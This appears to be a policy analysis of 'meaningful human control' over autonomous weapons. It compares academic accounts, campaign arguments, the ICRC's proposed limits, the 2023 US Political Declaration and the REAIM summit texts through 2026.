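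Amoroso and Tamburrini wrote in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) that the requirement for meaningful human control was still "little more than an empty box". They gave it content by identifying three roles that the law and ethics of war require people to fill. A person must act as a fail-safe to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians, and must be in a position to bear legal responsibility if the weapon's use breaks the law. A moral agent, which a machine is not, must also make the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

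They doubted that one level of control could serve these purposes for every weapon, so they proposed a default, with exceptions, in which a person selects the target or chooses among targets that software suggests. States could agree on the exceptions through "if-then" rules that account for the mission, where it happens and how the weapon works. A purely defensive system might need only a supervisor with a veto. They thought loitering, machine learning and swarming all raised serious concerns about control. Operators would also need training, and machines that can explain their choices, to avoid simply trusting the output.

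Only Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss loitering munitions directly, so applying the other accounts to the radar-hunting munition requires some interpretation. Suppose its crew sends it to search an inhabited district for up to an hour.

| Account | No data link after launch | A link lets the crew abort |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Scharre | Acceptable if a trained crew knows enough about the weapon, the emitters and the district to judge the attack lawful | No change, since they do not require a means of recall |
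| Roff and Moyes | Doubtful, because the crew's information ages during the search | Better, if fresh information reaches the crew in time |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Fails if the munition would still strike after a change that should stop it | Passes if the crew would notice such a change and act on it, and somebody meets the tracing condition |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails, because no person chose the radar | Still fails unless states have agreed on an exception |

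Horowitz and Scharre's version is hard to distinguish from the American standard, and a government could adopt it without giving up any weapon it now uses responsibly. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the clearest answers and put the burden of proof on whoever wants less control, but their exceptions would need the agreement of the same governments that resist a common standard. Roff and Moyes identify the right variables but give no threshold for any of them. The tracking test may be the most useful to an engineer, who can test many altered situations before the weapon enters service. It would be hard to enforce between states because an outsider would need access to the weapon, its software and the people who use it.

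### Why campaigners want control

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic argue for meaningful human control partly on grounds of accountability. A machine cannot be punished, and under their reading of the law, an operator would not be directly liable for a fully autonomous weapon's crimes because the weapon acted independently. The commander would usually not be indirectly liable either, having been unable to prevent or punish what the weapon did. If the law required meaningful control, a commander could be guilty of using a weapon without it, even if no one was harmed.

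This last step is the strongest part of the argument because it ties the offence to a decision that someone actually made. The supposed gap is probably narrower than they suggest. A commander who knowingly launches an unsuitable weapon is already accountable for that choice, and Roff and Moyes think much of the trouble comes from treating weapons as agents instead of tools. The difficult cases are reasonable launches that go wrong, such as when a sensor fault leads to a strike on a clinic. Under a rule on control, a court would still have no one to convict in such cases, but the crew would at least have to find out about the clinic before launching.

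Predictable effects are a more practical concern. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) used the example of the SMArt 155 shell, which may identify a combat vehicle by its engine heat, though a tractor, lorry or school bus might also match. The commander cannot say which vehicle the shell will hit, but can find out what else is in the area if it is small and the search is short. A larger area or a longer search always means less control when the surroundings are equally complex, but a wide stretch of sea may be easier to know than a few streets. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) added that a weapon with a broad target description might need tighter limits on area and time than one with a narrow description.

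The US directive also requires limits on area and time, but it ties them to the intentions of commanders and operators, while Article 36 ties them to the commander's knowledge. For example, a commander may intend to destroy every radar in a province without knowing what is next to most of them. A weapon that stayed within the province would satisfy the directive's rule on limits, though other American rules would still require the commander to estimate the harm to civilians. Article 36 would say the area was too large for anyone to control the attack.

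Human Rights Watch and IHRC argue from dignity that letting a machine decide who dies is degrading, however rarely it makes mistakes and even if it picks lawful targets, because it cannot grasp the value of a life or what its loss means. They add that empathy can restrain a human soldier from killing. In a related argument, Article 36 had held in its 2013 paper that legal rules such as proportionality have moral force because the people who apply them could choose to break them, and that nobody would want to deploy a machine with that freedom.

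The point about empathy is incomplete, because soldiers also kill out of fear and anger, which machines lack. The rest of the argument is more convincing for a weapon that searches for people than for one that searches for radars. Older weapons also pose a problem for it. Artillery kills soldiers whom the gunners never see, yet most people do not regard this as a separate affront to the soldiers' dignity. Campaigners can answer that a person at least decided to shell that place at that moment, but the crew of a munition confined to one trench for two minutes can say something similar.

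### The Red Cross's limits

In May 2021, the ICRC turned these concerns into limits that a commander could check before an attack. It called on states to adopt new binding rules prohibiting autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, as well as autonomous weapons that target people.

For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target, the duration and area of operation, and the scale of use, including the number of strikes. It would allow these weapons only where no civilians or civilian objects are present, and only with human supervision that permits timely intervention and deactivation. Its drafting proposals of August 2026 reflect the same concern with binding limits. The radar-hunting munition would meet the limit on targets, because a military radar is a military objective by nature. Over an inhabited district, it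 would fail the requirement that civilians be absent, even if it had an abort link and its crew had studied the map at length.

The ban on targeting people has a practical basis as well as an ethical one, because a soldier's legal status can change much faster than a tank's and a sensor may not register the change. Amoroso and Tamburrini are slightly more permissive. They would accept a sentry gun in a closed area without civilians, such as the zone between the two Koreas, if a person approved each attack and could check for anyone who was out of the fight. Most states' definitions of an autonomous weapon would exclude a gun that needed this approval, so their position is closer to the ICRC's than it seems.

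The prohibition does not entirely match the argument from dignity, because a weapon that targets tanks also kills their crews, and no human chose those particular deaths. The distinction between targeting people and targeting objects with people inside makes more sense as a rule about what sensors can reliably identify than as a rule about who should decide on a death.

### The objections and the replies

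The most common complaint is that nobody knows what "meaningful" means. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition, "meaningful human control" would be only "a pleasant-sounding catchphrase" and might make a problem look solved when it was not. Article 36 replied that "appropriate", "effective" and "sufficient" are just as vague until somebody specifies the control they describe. It preferred "meaningful" because the word applies generally, while "appropriate" depends on context. UNIDIR pointed out that the law of war already contains important terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering".

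The US directive leaves "appropriate" undefined too, so the complaint fails as an American argument, but the vagueness is still a problem. Article 36's elements of control are also vague in places, requiring "accurate" information and "timely" intervention, and the group admits that each element needs a further test of sufficiency. In a 2017 paper, it proposed developing these tests through national weapon reviews, under an international duty to ensure human control. Reviewers would ask, for example, what besides the intended target matches the weapon's target profile, and whether the commander can deactivate the weapon or change its settings after launch. These questions are specific enough to be useful, but each government would still judge its own answers.

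Horowitz and Scharre also objected that strict versions of the standard would outlaw weapons that hardly anyone considers controversial. They were referring to a 2014 statement in which the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, demanded "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. They wrote that no commander has had full awareness of a target area since the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a stone after throwing it. Because almost no past weapon meets this definition, it does little to identify what autonomy changes.

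This objection is stronger against the academics' statement than against Article 36's version, which requires "adequate" information and which Horowitz and Scharre themselves called more appropriate. Article 36 also says that weapons may need to allow intervention if they operate for longer periods, so its version does not necessarily rule out a shell that lands within a minute. Armed forces also do not accept every existing weapon in every setting. Britain's Brimstone missile originally chose its own targets within an area that the crew had set. The rules of engagement in Afghanistan did not allow this, and in 2007 the Royal Air Force ordered a modification that let crews pick the target by laser.

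### Whether the two phrases mean the same thing

In December 2016 Roff gave delegates in Geneva a briefing paper that compared "meaningful human control" with the American "appropriate human judgment". She concluded that the two were "essentially saying the same thing", as she later put it in her CERL essay. Both place legal duties on people, not weapons. Both also fit American doctrine, which already uses "control" in two senses. Positive control is the assurance that forces carry out authorised orders, and negative control is the prevention of unauthorised use.

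Her comparison depends on understanding control as a set of processes and rules. She argues that nobody has ever had physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether a slingshot or a nuclear missile. She considers it illogical, and perhaps inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a person fired the mortar. The idea of meaningful human control never required anyone to push a button for each shot, and she thinks people who say it did have misunderstood it.

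The advocacy group Article 36 accepted in 2013 that existing weapons make the final choice of target within an area set by a commander. In 2017 it wrote that its emphasis on control did not mean it rejected judgment, because control is how people apply their judgment to the way a machine works. This is quite close to the American view that control is a means to an end.

The two phrases can mean the same thing, but several of the people who use them mean different things by them. One difference is the level at which a person must decide. Roff and Moyes required control at the tactical level, attack by attack, and ruled out relying on orders from higher up. The US directive calls for appropriate judgment "over the use of force" and does not require a weapon to stop for a new decision between attacks. If a commander sent twenty munitions to hunt radars across a province for a day, the Pentagon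 could find the level of judgment appropriate, while Roff and Moyes would ask how many attacks this involved and who had judged each one. Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic are even further from the American position, because they think only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee control.

### Embedded judgment and human command

More recent proposals would replace "meaningful human control" with "embedded human judgment" or "meaningful human command". On a natural reading, judgment is embedded when people build it into a system beforehand through its target profiles, search area and rules for breaking off an attack. This describes how many weapons work, and it suits the American view that a fairly simple machine can carry out a commander's legal decision. In 2013 Article 36 asked how far programming could count as "human" control. In 2016 it answered that people cannot program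 legal judgment into a machine in advance, because the law requires them to judge case by case. Adopting "embedded human judgment" would settle that dispute in favour of those who think they can.

"Command" emphasises who may authorise force and what they may delegate. Roff considers delegation the real issue in most arguments about autonomous weapons, and armies have long experience with it, since commanders answer for subordinates they do not directly control. But unlike a munition, a subordinate can understand an order, refuse an unlawful one and face trial for obeying it. Talk of commanding a weapon therefore risks treating it as a soldier, which Article 36 and Roff have warned against.

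Either phrase could cover the radar-hunting munition without a data link, as long as the crew had set sensible limits and had the authority to launch. If the enemy radar operators surrendered twenty minutes into the flight, the judgment the crew made at launch would be twenty minutes out of date, and they could not send the munition a new command.

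## The US-led Political Declaration of 2023

In 2023 the United States asked other governments to endorse something close to its own policy on military AI. Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, presented a draft on 16 February at the first REAIM summit in The Hague. The U.S. State Department's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) drew heavily on Pentagon documents, including Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon had reissued three weeks before the summit. No other government publicly signed the draft. The State Department negotiated a revised text and released it in November, and dozens of governments endorsed it.

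The Declaration is much broader than the directive because it covers every military use of AI. These uses include weapons, decision-support systems and intelligence analysis, but also payroll, accounting and recruitment, according to a paragraph-by-paragraph commentary by two Pentagon advisers (Steene and Jenks 2023). Only one of them, Shawn Steene, had helped to develop the Declaration. The text describes autonomy as a spectrum, so governments could endorse it without first agreeing on which weapons are autonomous. The two advisers stress that the Declaration does not add to or change anyone's legal obligations.

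### The two versions side by side

*State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*, an article in the trade magazine Inside Unmanned Systems, reproduced the twelve clauses of the February draft. The final *Political Declaration* has ten measures, lettered A to J, followed by six commitments.

| Subject | February 2023 draft | November 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Adopt, publish and implement principles for responsible military AI | Adopt and implement "these principles" (A) |
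| Law | Take steps such as legal reviews, so that forces "only" use AI consistently with international law | The same without "only"; also consider how AI could improve the protection of civilians (B) |
| Nuclear weapons | Maintain "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to decisions on their use | Nothing |
| Senior officials | Oversee "all" military AI with high-consequence applications | Oversee such AI "effectively and appropriately" (C) |
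| Bias | Take "deliberate steps" to minimise unintended bias | Take "proactive steps" (D) |
| Care | Exercise "appropriate care, including appropriate levels of human judgment" | Exercise "appropriate care" (E) |
| Records | Use auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Make them transparent to, and auditable by, "relevant defense personnel" (F) |
| Training | Train users and approvers so that they can make "context-informed judgments" | Train them to make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and to mitigate automation bias (G) |
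| Purpose | Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | The same (H) |
| Testing | Test rigorously throughout a system's life; monitor systems that keep learning | Nearly the same, with monitoring as one possible method (I) |
| Failures | Build in the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate | Implement "appropriate safeguards", with these abilities as examples (J) |
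| Further talks | Continue discussions, including on exports of military AI | Continue discussions, with no mention of exports (among the commitments) |

In *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), Michael Depp, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, attributed most of the changes to haggling over individual words. He thought nearly all of them were improvements or very minor, and he welcomed the new reference to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. He mistakenly wrote that the final text had abandoned the commitment to keep discussing implementation, which the negotiators had only moved to the list of commitments at the end.

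Depp's verdict is a little generous. Governments no longer have to publish their principles, although they promise to release "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures. Depp counted the addition of "transparent" in measure F as a gain for accountability, but according to Steene and Jenks, the measure does not entitle anyone outside a country's defence establishment to see the records. The change to measure J matters most for weapons. The draft called on states to design AI systems so that people could switch them off, but the final text gives this as one example of an appropriate safeguard.

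### How "human judgment" dropped out

Directive 3000.09 covers human judgment in a paragraph on weapon design and care in a separate paragraph on weapon use. The February draft of the declaration made judgment a part of care, and the November text kept only care. The final declaration, which US diplomats recruited more than forty other governments to endorse, therefore omits the phrase about human judgment that they had defended for years against "meaningful human control".

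There seems to be no public explanation for the deletion. Depp does not mention it, and Steene and Jenks discuss the word "relevant" in measure E but not the missing phrase. They explain "appropriate care" using a 2022 Pentagon strategy, which describes it as considering the risks of an AI project from the outset and reducing them, while still developing AI at the pace the department needs. That is good advice for managing a project, but it gives an officer little guidance on whether to attack. Steene and Jenks add elsewhere that care includes following the law of armed conflict.

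Several explanations are plausible. Some of the endorsers preferred "human control" in the Geneva talks and may not have wanted to side with the American phrase, and the final text includes a commitment not to prejudice discussions elsewhere. "Appropriate levels of human judgment" also makes more sense for a missile than for payroll software. Or the negotiators may have considered the phrase redundant, because measure G already covered judgment and they had just added the word "appropriate" to it. Nothing on the public record supports one of these explanations over the others.

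Measure G is a weak substitute for the directive's rule. It requires states to train people to be able to make judgments "on the use of those systems". Steene and Jenks go further and write that personnel "must" make them. But neither the measure nor the commentary obliges designers to build systems that allow for judgment, so an operator who fully understands a system's limitations could still have only four seconds to approve a strike.

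### The nuclear clause

Under the draft's nuclear clause, states would have kept people in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. These actions include the analysis and warnings that reach a leader as well as the launch itself. The Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* called the clause a central proposal of the draft.

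According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, Britain, France and the United States had already made the same commitment in August 2022, in a joint paper for a conference on the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. The final Declaration does not mention nuclear weapons.

Depp reports that the reason in this case was that many signatories thought agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimise them, which they did not want to do. This fits the list of endorsers, which includes Austria, Ireland and Malta, all parties to the 2017 treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons. A government that rejects these weapons may reasonably hesitate to endorse rules on how to decide to use them.

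The deletion changed little for the United States, which had already adopted the commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. It mattered more for nuclear-armed states that had made no such commitment. Depp listed India, Pakistan and Israel, none of which had signed the Declaration either. He suggested pursuing the clause among the five permanent members of the Security Council instead, though he expected Russia to resist. In December 2025, Britain, France and the United States were among the nine states that voted against a United Nations resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems.

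Without the nuclear clause, the Declaration no longer contains the phrase "human control". The word "control" appears only once, in the opening paragraph, which states that military AI needs to be accountable, including through use "within a responsible human chain of command and control".

### Control without the word

"Command and control" is the military term for the authority and arrangements through which commanders direct their forces. A responsible human chain of command and control ensures that someone with authority is accountable for each use of a system, but not that this person knows what the system is about to strike. The sentence is also in the preamble, not among the ten measures that the endorsers promised to implement.

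Measure J comes closest to control over a weapon that is already operating, because it refers to detecting unintended consequences and to disengaging or deactivating a system. But it gives these abilities only as examples, and they come into play when a system shows "unintended behavior". The radar-hunting munition behaves as intended when it dives onto a radar of the right type, even if the radar's crew has already surrendered. The measure also doesn't require a person to do the deactivating. Steene and Jenks illustrate it with automatic self-destruct systems on space rockets, which they prefer to manual ones because they react much faster. Such a system is a good safeguard for a rocket that veers off course, but it leaves the decision to destroy the rocket to a second machine.

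Well-defined uses (measure H) can provide a great deal of control if a government defines them narrowly. A munition designed, tested and cleared only for attacking one type of radar at sea cannot do much harm in a city if the navy keeps to that use, whereas one cleared for "suppressing enemy air defences" could be used almost anywhere. The Declaration does not specify how narrow the definitions must be. It also omits the directive's limits on time and area. This may be its most significant omission for autonomous weapons, because such limits restrict what can happen after launch even when nobody can intervene.

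Senior oversight and legal review let an institution control which systems its forces acquire and field. Steene and Jenks cite the Pentagon's senior reviews as an example of measure C, and point out that the measure covers development and deployment but not use. Testing tells commanders how a weapon is likely to behave, which they need to know to make a well-informed decision to launch it. Audits of data and design help investigators trace failures. Roff and Moyes distinguished control before a war, during attacks and after failures. Most of the Declaration concerns control before a war, and very little of it concerns control during attacks.

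The Declaration does more than the directive on decision-support systems. The Pentagon's senior review would not apply to software that lists radar sites for an officer to approve. Measure C would apply if the government regards the software as having high-consequence applications, which is hard to deny when its output leads to missile strikes. Measure G, on training, applies to the officer. Steene and Jenks describe automation bias as "reflexively or thoughtlessly" agreeing with a system's recommendations, and regard sufficient understanding of the system as the remedy. Training probably helps, but the text contains nothing about how much time or information the officer must have.

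Each government decides for itself how much the declaration requires of it. Six of the ten measures contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Steene and Jenks explain that "appropriate" safeguards and tests should be stricter where a failure would do more damage. This is sensible and gives more guidance than the directive does on "appropriate levels" of judgment, but nobody endorsed their commentary.

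### Who endorsed it

The State Department had not announced any endorsers by 30 October 2023, when the American Journal of International Law published *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023). Two days later, in London, Vice President Kamala Harris announced 32. On 13 November the State Department named 45 countries besides the United States. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), an article from the Pentagon's news service, reported a total of 47 on 22 November. The total was 51 by January 2024. It had reached 54 by the endorsers' first plenary meeting on 19 and 20 March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

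More than half of the endorsers are European. The others include Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Morocco, Malawi and Libya, so support extended beyond American allies. Depp noted in March 2024 that some allies had not signed, including Norway, a NATO member, and the Philippines, where the United States might want to base autonomous systems.

China had also not endorsed the Declaration by September 2024 (Carnegie Council, 2024), although it had endorsed the REAIM summit's own document in February 2023. Russia was missing from the November 2023 list. So among the countries most likely to use AI in a large war, mainly the United States and its partners endorsed the Declaration. Depp similarly wrote that talking only to those who already agree "is simply writing down an existing norm".

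The two-day plenary drew 161 participants from 60 countries. The endorsing states drew up plans there for three working groups, which Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States were to chair. Austria was also leading the effort at the United Nations to start negotiations on autonomous weapons.

### Whether it headed off a treaty

Campaigners suspected from the start that the Declaration was meant to prevent a treaty. According to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, an official of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called the February draft the most backward position any state had taken in years and accused the United States of trying to "radically undermine" the work towards a treaty.

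The suspicion was reasonable, because the United States already opposed a binding agreement in Geneva. In May 2023 it and six other countries proposed draft articles there that restated existing law, and in July the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026. The final Declaration appeared in the same autumn as the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Depp, who supported the Declaration, described it as an American attempt to "set the tone" ahead of these discussions, with "responsible use" as the alternative to a ban. One of the Declaration's official goals was to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly. Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023) concluded that Washington had got other nations to endorse its idea of responsible use without ruling out the weapons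 that activists want to ban.

It is much less clear that the Declaration had the effect campaigners feared. Endorsing it did not stop governments from asking for more. In September 2025 Brazil read a statement in Geneva for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate an instrument on autonomous weapons, though the statement left open whether the instrument should be binding. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists the 42. Eighteen of them, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, had been on the State Department's list of endorsers in November 2023. Geneva's consensus rule is enough to explain the lack of a treaty, with or without the Declaration.

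The Declaration may still have given reluctant governments something to point to when others accused them of doing nothing. Bruun and colleagues report a related concern from Guterres's 2025 survey of governments' views, that initiatives outside the United Nations could fragment the debate and undermine more inclusive efforts. Such effects are hard to measure.

The Declaration's defenders can point first to its scope. It dealt with systems that no proposed treaty on autonomous weapons would have regulated, such as software that lists radar sites for an officer to approve, and to that extent it was not competing with a treaty. Many of the contributors to Guterres's survey saw particular risks in AI that, like this software, supports decisions to use force. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) credits the Declaration and the REAIM summits with moving the international debate beyond autonomous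 weapons.

Supporters of the Declaration can also argue that it was open to governments that would sign nothing stronger. This is partly true. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia endorsed it, and all four had joined the United States in proposing the draft articles in Geneva as an alternative to new law. Their public commitment to testing, training and senior oversight had some value. But the argument would be much stronger if China, India, Israel or Russia had also endorsed the Declaration, and none did. It also assumes that the governments that preferred a soft text would keep to it.

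### The Declaration since January 2025

The United States stopped promoting the Declaration after Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026) states that Washington "has suspended its efforts" despite considerable support among like-minded states. Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* had already described the training and assistance under the Declaration as "previously done" in February 2026. Horowitz was a Pentagon official when the State Department launched the draft, so he had no obvious reason to dismiss the project.

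The administration does not appear to have formally withdrawn its endorsement, but it has stopped mentioning the Declaration, even where a mention would have helped its case. In its *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures and International Security* (2025), prepared for a General Assembly committee that October, the United States claimed to set "the global gold standard for responsible military use of AI" but did not mention the Declaration.

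The same is true of the United States' *Explanation of vote* on a resolution about military AI at that session. American diplomats voted against the resolution, rejected any attempt by the UN to "assert control over AI", and said they welcomed engagement on the subject outside the UN. The Declaration, which their own government had started, was that kind of engagement. The diplomats cited the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons and its ethical principles for AI, both purely national, as evidence of American leadership.

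In June 2026 the UN held three days of informal exchanges in Geneva on military AI. Klare (2026) reported that the United States was among the countries that did not attend, and Just Security called it the most notable absentee. Russia, which like the United States had voted against the resolution, sent a delegation.

The Declaration still stands. The other endorsers' commitments do not depend on American participation, and the text calls for continued discussions among all of them. But it set no dates for these discussions and created no permanent body to organise them, and the State Department had hosted the plenary. The measures closest to existing Pentagon policy, such as testing and senior review, will probably last as long as that policy does. The promises to share information and help other armed forces are less likely to last. Horowitz and Kahn suggested that middle powers take over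 some of that work through the REAIM summits, which the Netherlands had started and which had never depended on American leadership.

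## The REAIM Call to Action and Blueprint for Action

The Netherlands organised the first REAIM summit in The Hague on 15 and 16 February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. About 2,000 people from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups attended, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023). South Korea hosted the second summit in Seoul in September 2024, and Spain hosted the third in A Coruña in February 2026. Each summit ended with a text that governments could endorse and that created no legal obligations. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* notes that, unlike the Geneva talks, the summits cover every military use of AI and consider non-binding measures.

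When the Government of the Netherlands (2022) invited proposals for the first REAIM summit, it wrote that concerns about autonomous weapons should be addressed "in the appropriate fora", and that the summit would take up the broader topic of military AI. The REAIM texts therefore had to make sense for logistics software as well as missiles, and be acceptable to governments that were still arguing about autonomous weapons in Geneva.

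### Oversight and responsibility in the Call to Action

REAIM's Call to Action (2023) uses neither "appropriate human judgment" nor "meaningful human control". The words "judgment", "control" and "weapon" do not appear in its 25 points. Its points about people mostly concern responsibility and oversight.

The endorsers "will work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when they use military AI. The same point notes that AI can "shape and impact decision making", so the drafters evidently knew that software can influence a choice that a person formally makes. However, someone can be accountable for a decision without having thought much about it. A commander who approves a list of radar sites to strike is accountable for the strikes whether they spent an hour or a few seconds reading it.

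The endorsers stress the importance of "appropriate safeguards and human oversight of the use of AI systems". Oversight usually means watching an activity with some power to correct it, but the Call to Action does not specify when this should happen. An operator who follows an attack on a screen is overseeing the system, but an inspector who reads the logs a month later could also claim to be.

The sentence on oversight ends with the qualification that endorsers should bear in mind "human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". This could support opposite policies. If officers can properly check only so many targets in an hour, an army could slow down the software's recommendations until the officers can keep up. Or it could decide that the officers take too long and have them check less. The second policy is sensible for a ship's missile defences, where the crew has seconds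 to react, but it would be dangerous for planned strikes on radar sites near houses. The Call to Action does not distinguish between these cases. Still, mentioning the problem was useful, since the US-led Political Declaration of the same year does not address how much time an operator needs.

The Call to Action also recommends research and training on how much users should rely on AI, and asks that military personnel "sufficiently understand" the systems they use, including the effects of biased data. It warns both that adopting AI too late may put a state at a military disadvantage and that adopting it too early may cause inadvertent harm.

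Endorsing the REAIM 2023 Call to Action required little of countries. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM 2023 Endorsing Countries and Territories* (2023), the listed countries "underline the need" to put responsible military AI higher on the political agenda and to promote initiatives that help. The United States and China both signed. Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that human rights experts and academics criticised the text for failing to address AI-guided drones, among other concerns.

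### "Appropriate human involvement" in the Blueprint

REAIM's Blueprint for Action (2024) is more specific than the Call to Action. It names AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention. It also makes "human involvement" a principle, whereas the Call to Action used the phrase only in its introduction, in a list of concerns held by people around the world.

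The new principle requires "appropriate" human involvement in the development, deployment and use of military AI, including "appropriate measures that relate to human judgement and control over the use of force".

An engineer who labels training images is involved in developing a weapon, a technician who loads it is involved in deploying it, and an officer who approves a strike is involved in using it. The breadth of the word "involved" is useful because, long before an attack, engineers make many of the choices that determine how a weapon behaves. But the principle does not specify what any of these people must know or be able to change.

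The second half of the clause concerns a point closer to the moment of attack, and it joins "judgement" and "control" with "and". "Judgement" comes first, but the clause does not rank it above "control" or treat control as a means of carrying out judgment, as American diplomats do. The clause also does not settle cases where one is present without the other. The crew of a radar-hunting munition without a data link may judge the attack carefully at launch and then have no control over it for an hour. A government that favours the American standard can cite the Blueprint to argue that the crew's judgment was enough, while a government that favours meaningful human control can cite it to object that the crew could not call off the strike.

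The weakest words in the clause are "measures that relate to", which would cover both a rule that every loitering munition must have an abort link and a lecture on automation bias. The clause does not require the measures to be enough for anyone to exercise judgment or control. The Pentagon's design rule is stricter because it requires weapons to allow for judgment. The United States therefore endorsed a weaker standard on judgment in the Blueprint than it already required of its own forces. That may be why it could accept the pairing of "judgment" and "control" in Seoul, even though its diplomats have objected to similar wording in the Geneva compromise phrase.

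Officials have described the clause in different ways. South Korea hosted the summit, and its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) summarised the clause as "maintaining an appropriate human involvement", leaving out both judgment and control. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Background* page for the third summit lists "appropriate human judgment and control" among the principles of the first two summits. It also describes the Blueprint as containing principles to ensure "meaningful human control", a phrase the Blueprint does not use. In a speech published by the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a minister told the Seoul summit that autonomous weapons should not make life-and-death decisions without "appropriate human oversight", which is closer to the wording from the Hague summit.

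Two other principles in the Blueprint are that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines" and that personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what an AI system produces. The word "trust" is a little unfortunate, since people who trust a system too much are more likely to approve its mistakes. The Blueprint also omits the earlier point about the limits of human time and capacity.

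### The nuclear sentence

The Blueprint is firmest on nuclear weapons. It says that it is "especially crucial to maintain human control and involvement" in every step that informs or carries out a state's decision to use them. This wording is almost the same as the nuclear clause that negotiators had cut from the Political Declaration. The Blueprint adds that it is "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons", which probably made the sentence easier to accept for governments that want to abolish these weapons.

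The endorsers accepted "maintain human control" for nuclear weapons but only "measures that relate to" control for everything else. The difference makes political sense because nuclear decisions are rare and leaders expect to make them personally, whereas many armed forces already own missile defences and munitions that select targets without human intervention.

### What was left of control in A Coruña

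Spain, the host, wanted the third summit to focus on putting principles into practice. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote on its *FAQS* page that AI must always leave people with "responsibility and control, especially in critical decisions such as the use of force", but the text the summit produced does not go that far.

According to REAIM's Pathways to Action (2026), decision-support software should "support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". For military AI in general, the kind and "degree of human involvement" should suit the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors "such as training and fatigue".

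The sentence on judgment covers only decision support, so it applies to software that lists radar sites for an officer to approve but not to a munition that finds radar sites on its own. For such a munition, the text requires only appropriate involvement. The text no longer includes the phrases "human control" and "use of force" or the sentence on nuclear weapons. The word "control" still appears only in a list of risks that includes "loss of control" and in a recommendation to set out clear "chains of command and control" so that individuals are responsible for operations involving AI.

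The list of factors is still an improvement, because it gives a clearer idea than either earlier text of what "appropriate" depends on. Its mention of fatigue also returns to the point from The Hague about human limits. An officer near the end of a night shift who has already approved fifty targets is less likely to catch an error in the fifty-first, and a government that took the list seriously would have to plan for that. But the list sets no minimum level of human involvement, and most of its factors could justify less involvement as easily as more.

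Pathways to Action gives much more detail on procedure. It recommends that operators have a structured period of training and familiarisation before using a system in operations, and that governments tie each system to the defined uses for which they have tested it, keep audit trails, and have ways to report incidents. It also recommends that states and individuals be accountable for omissions as well as actions, and that governments consider naming a chief responsible AI officer in each relevant department. Several of these measures resemble those in the Political Declaration.

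Some of the detail comes from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body that the Dutch government announced at the first summit. The commission published its final report in September 2025. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore school of international studies, finds that Pathways to Action reflects only two of the commission's five core recommendations. One of the omitted recommendations was a legally binding agreement to keep human control over decisions to authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

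RSIS finds the nuclear omission unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want others to set conditions on their arsenals. This explains the lack of a binding agreement well, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of any sentence at all, because the United States had endorsed one in Seoul, and Britain, France and the United States had all made the same commitment in 2022. Ermert (2026) reported in *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for the German news site heise, that Denise Garcia, a member of the commission, called at the summit for a hard red line against using AI in decisions on nuclear weapons.

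### Who endorsed the three texts

Counts of the endorsing countries vary, partly because some governments joined after the summits had ended. For the first summit, Dutch foreign minister Wopke Hoekstra gave a figure of more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (2023). Courthouse News reported 60, with another 20 that attended but had not signed. A month later, Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57. For the second summit, Lee's *South Korea summit announces ‘blueprint’ for using AI in the military* reported that 96 countries sent government representatives, and the South Korean foreign ministry counted 61 endorsers.

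In *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, Waldersee (2026) reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending the third REAIM summit had endorsed its declaration on the closing day. More have joined since, and the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45.

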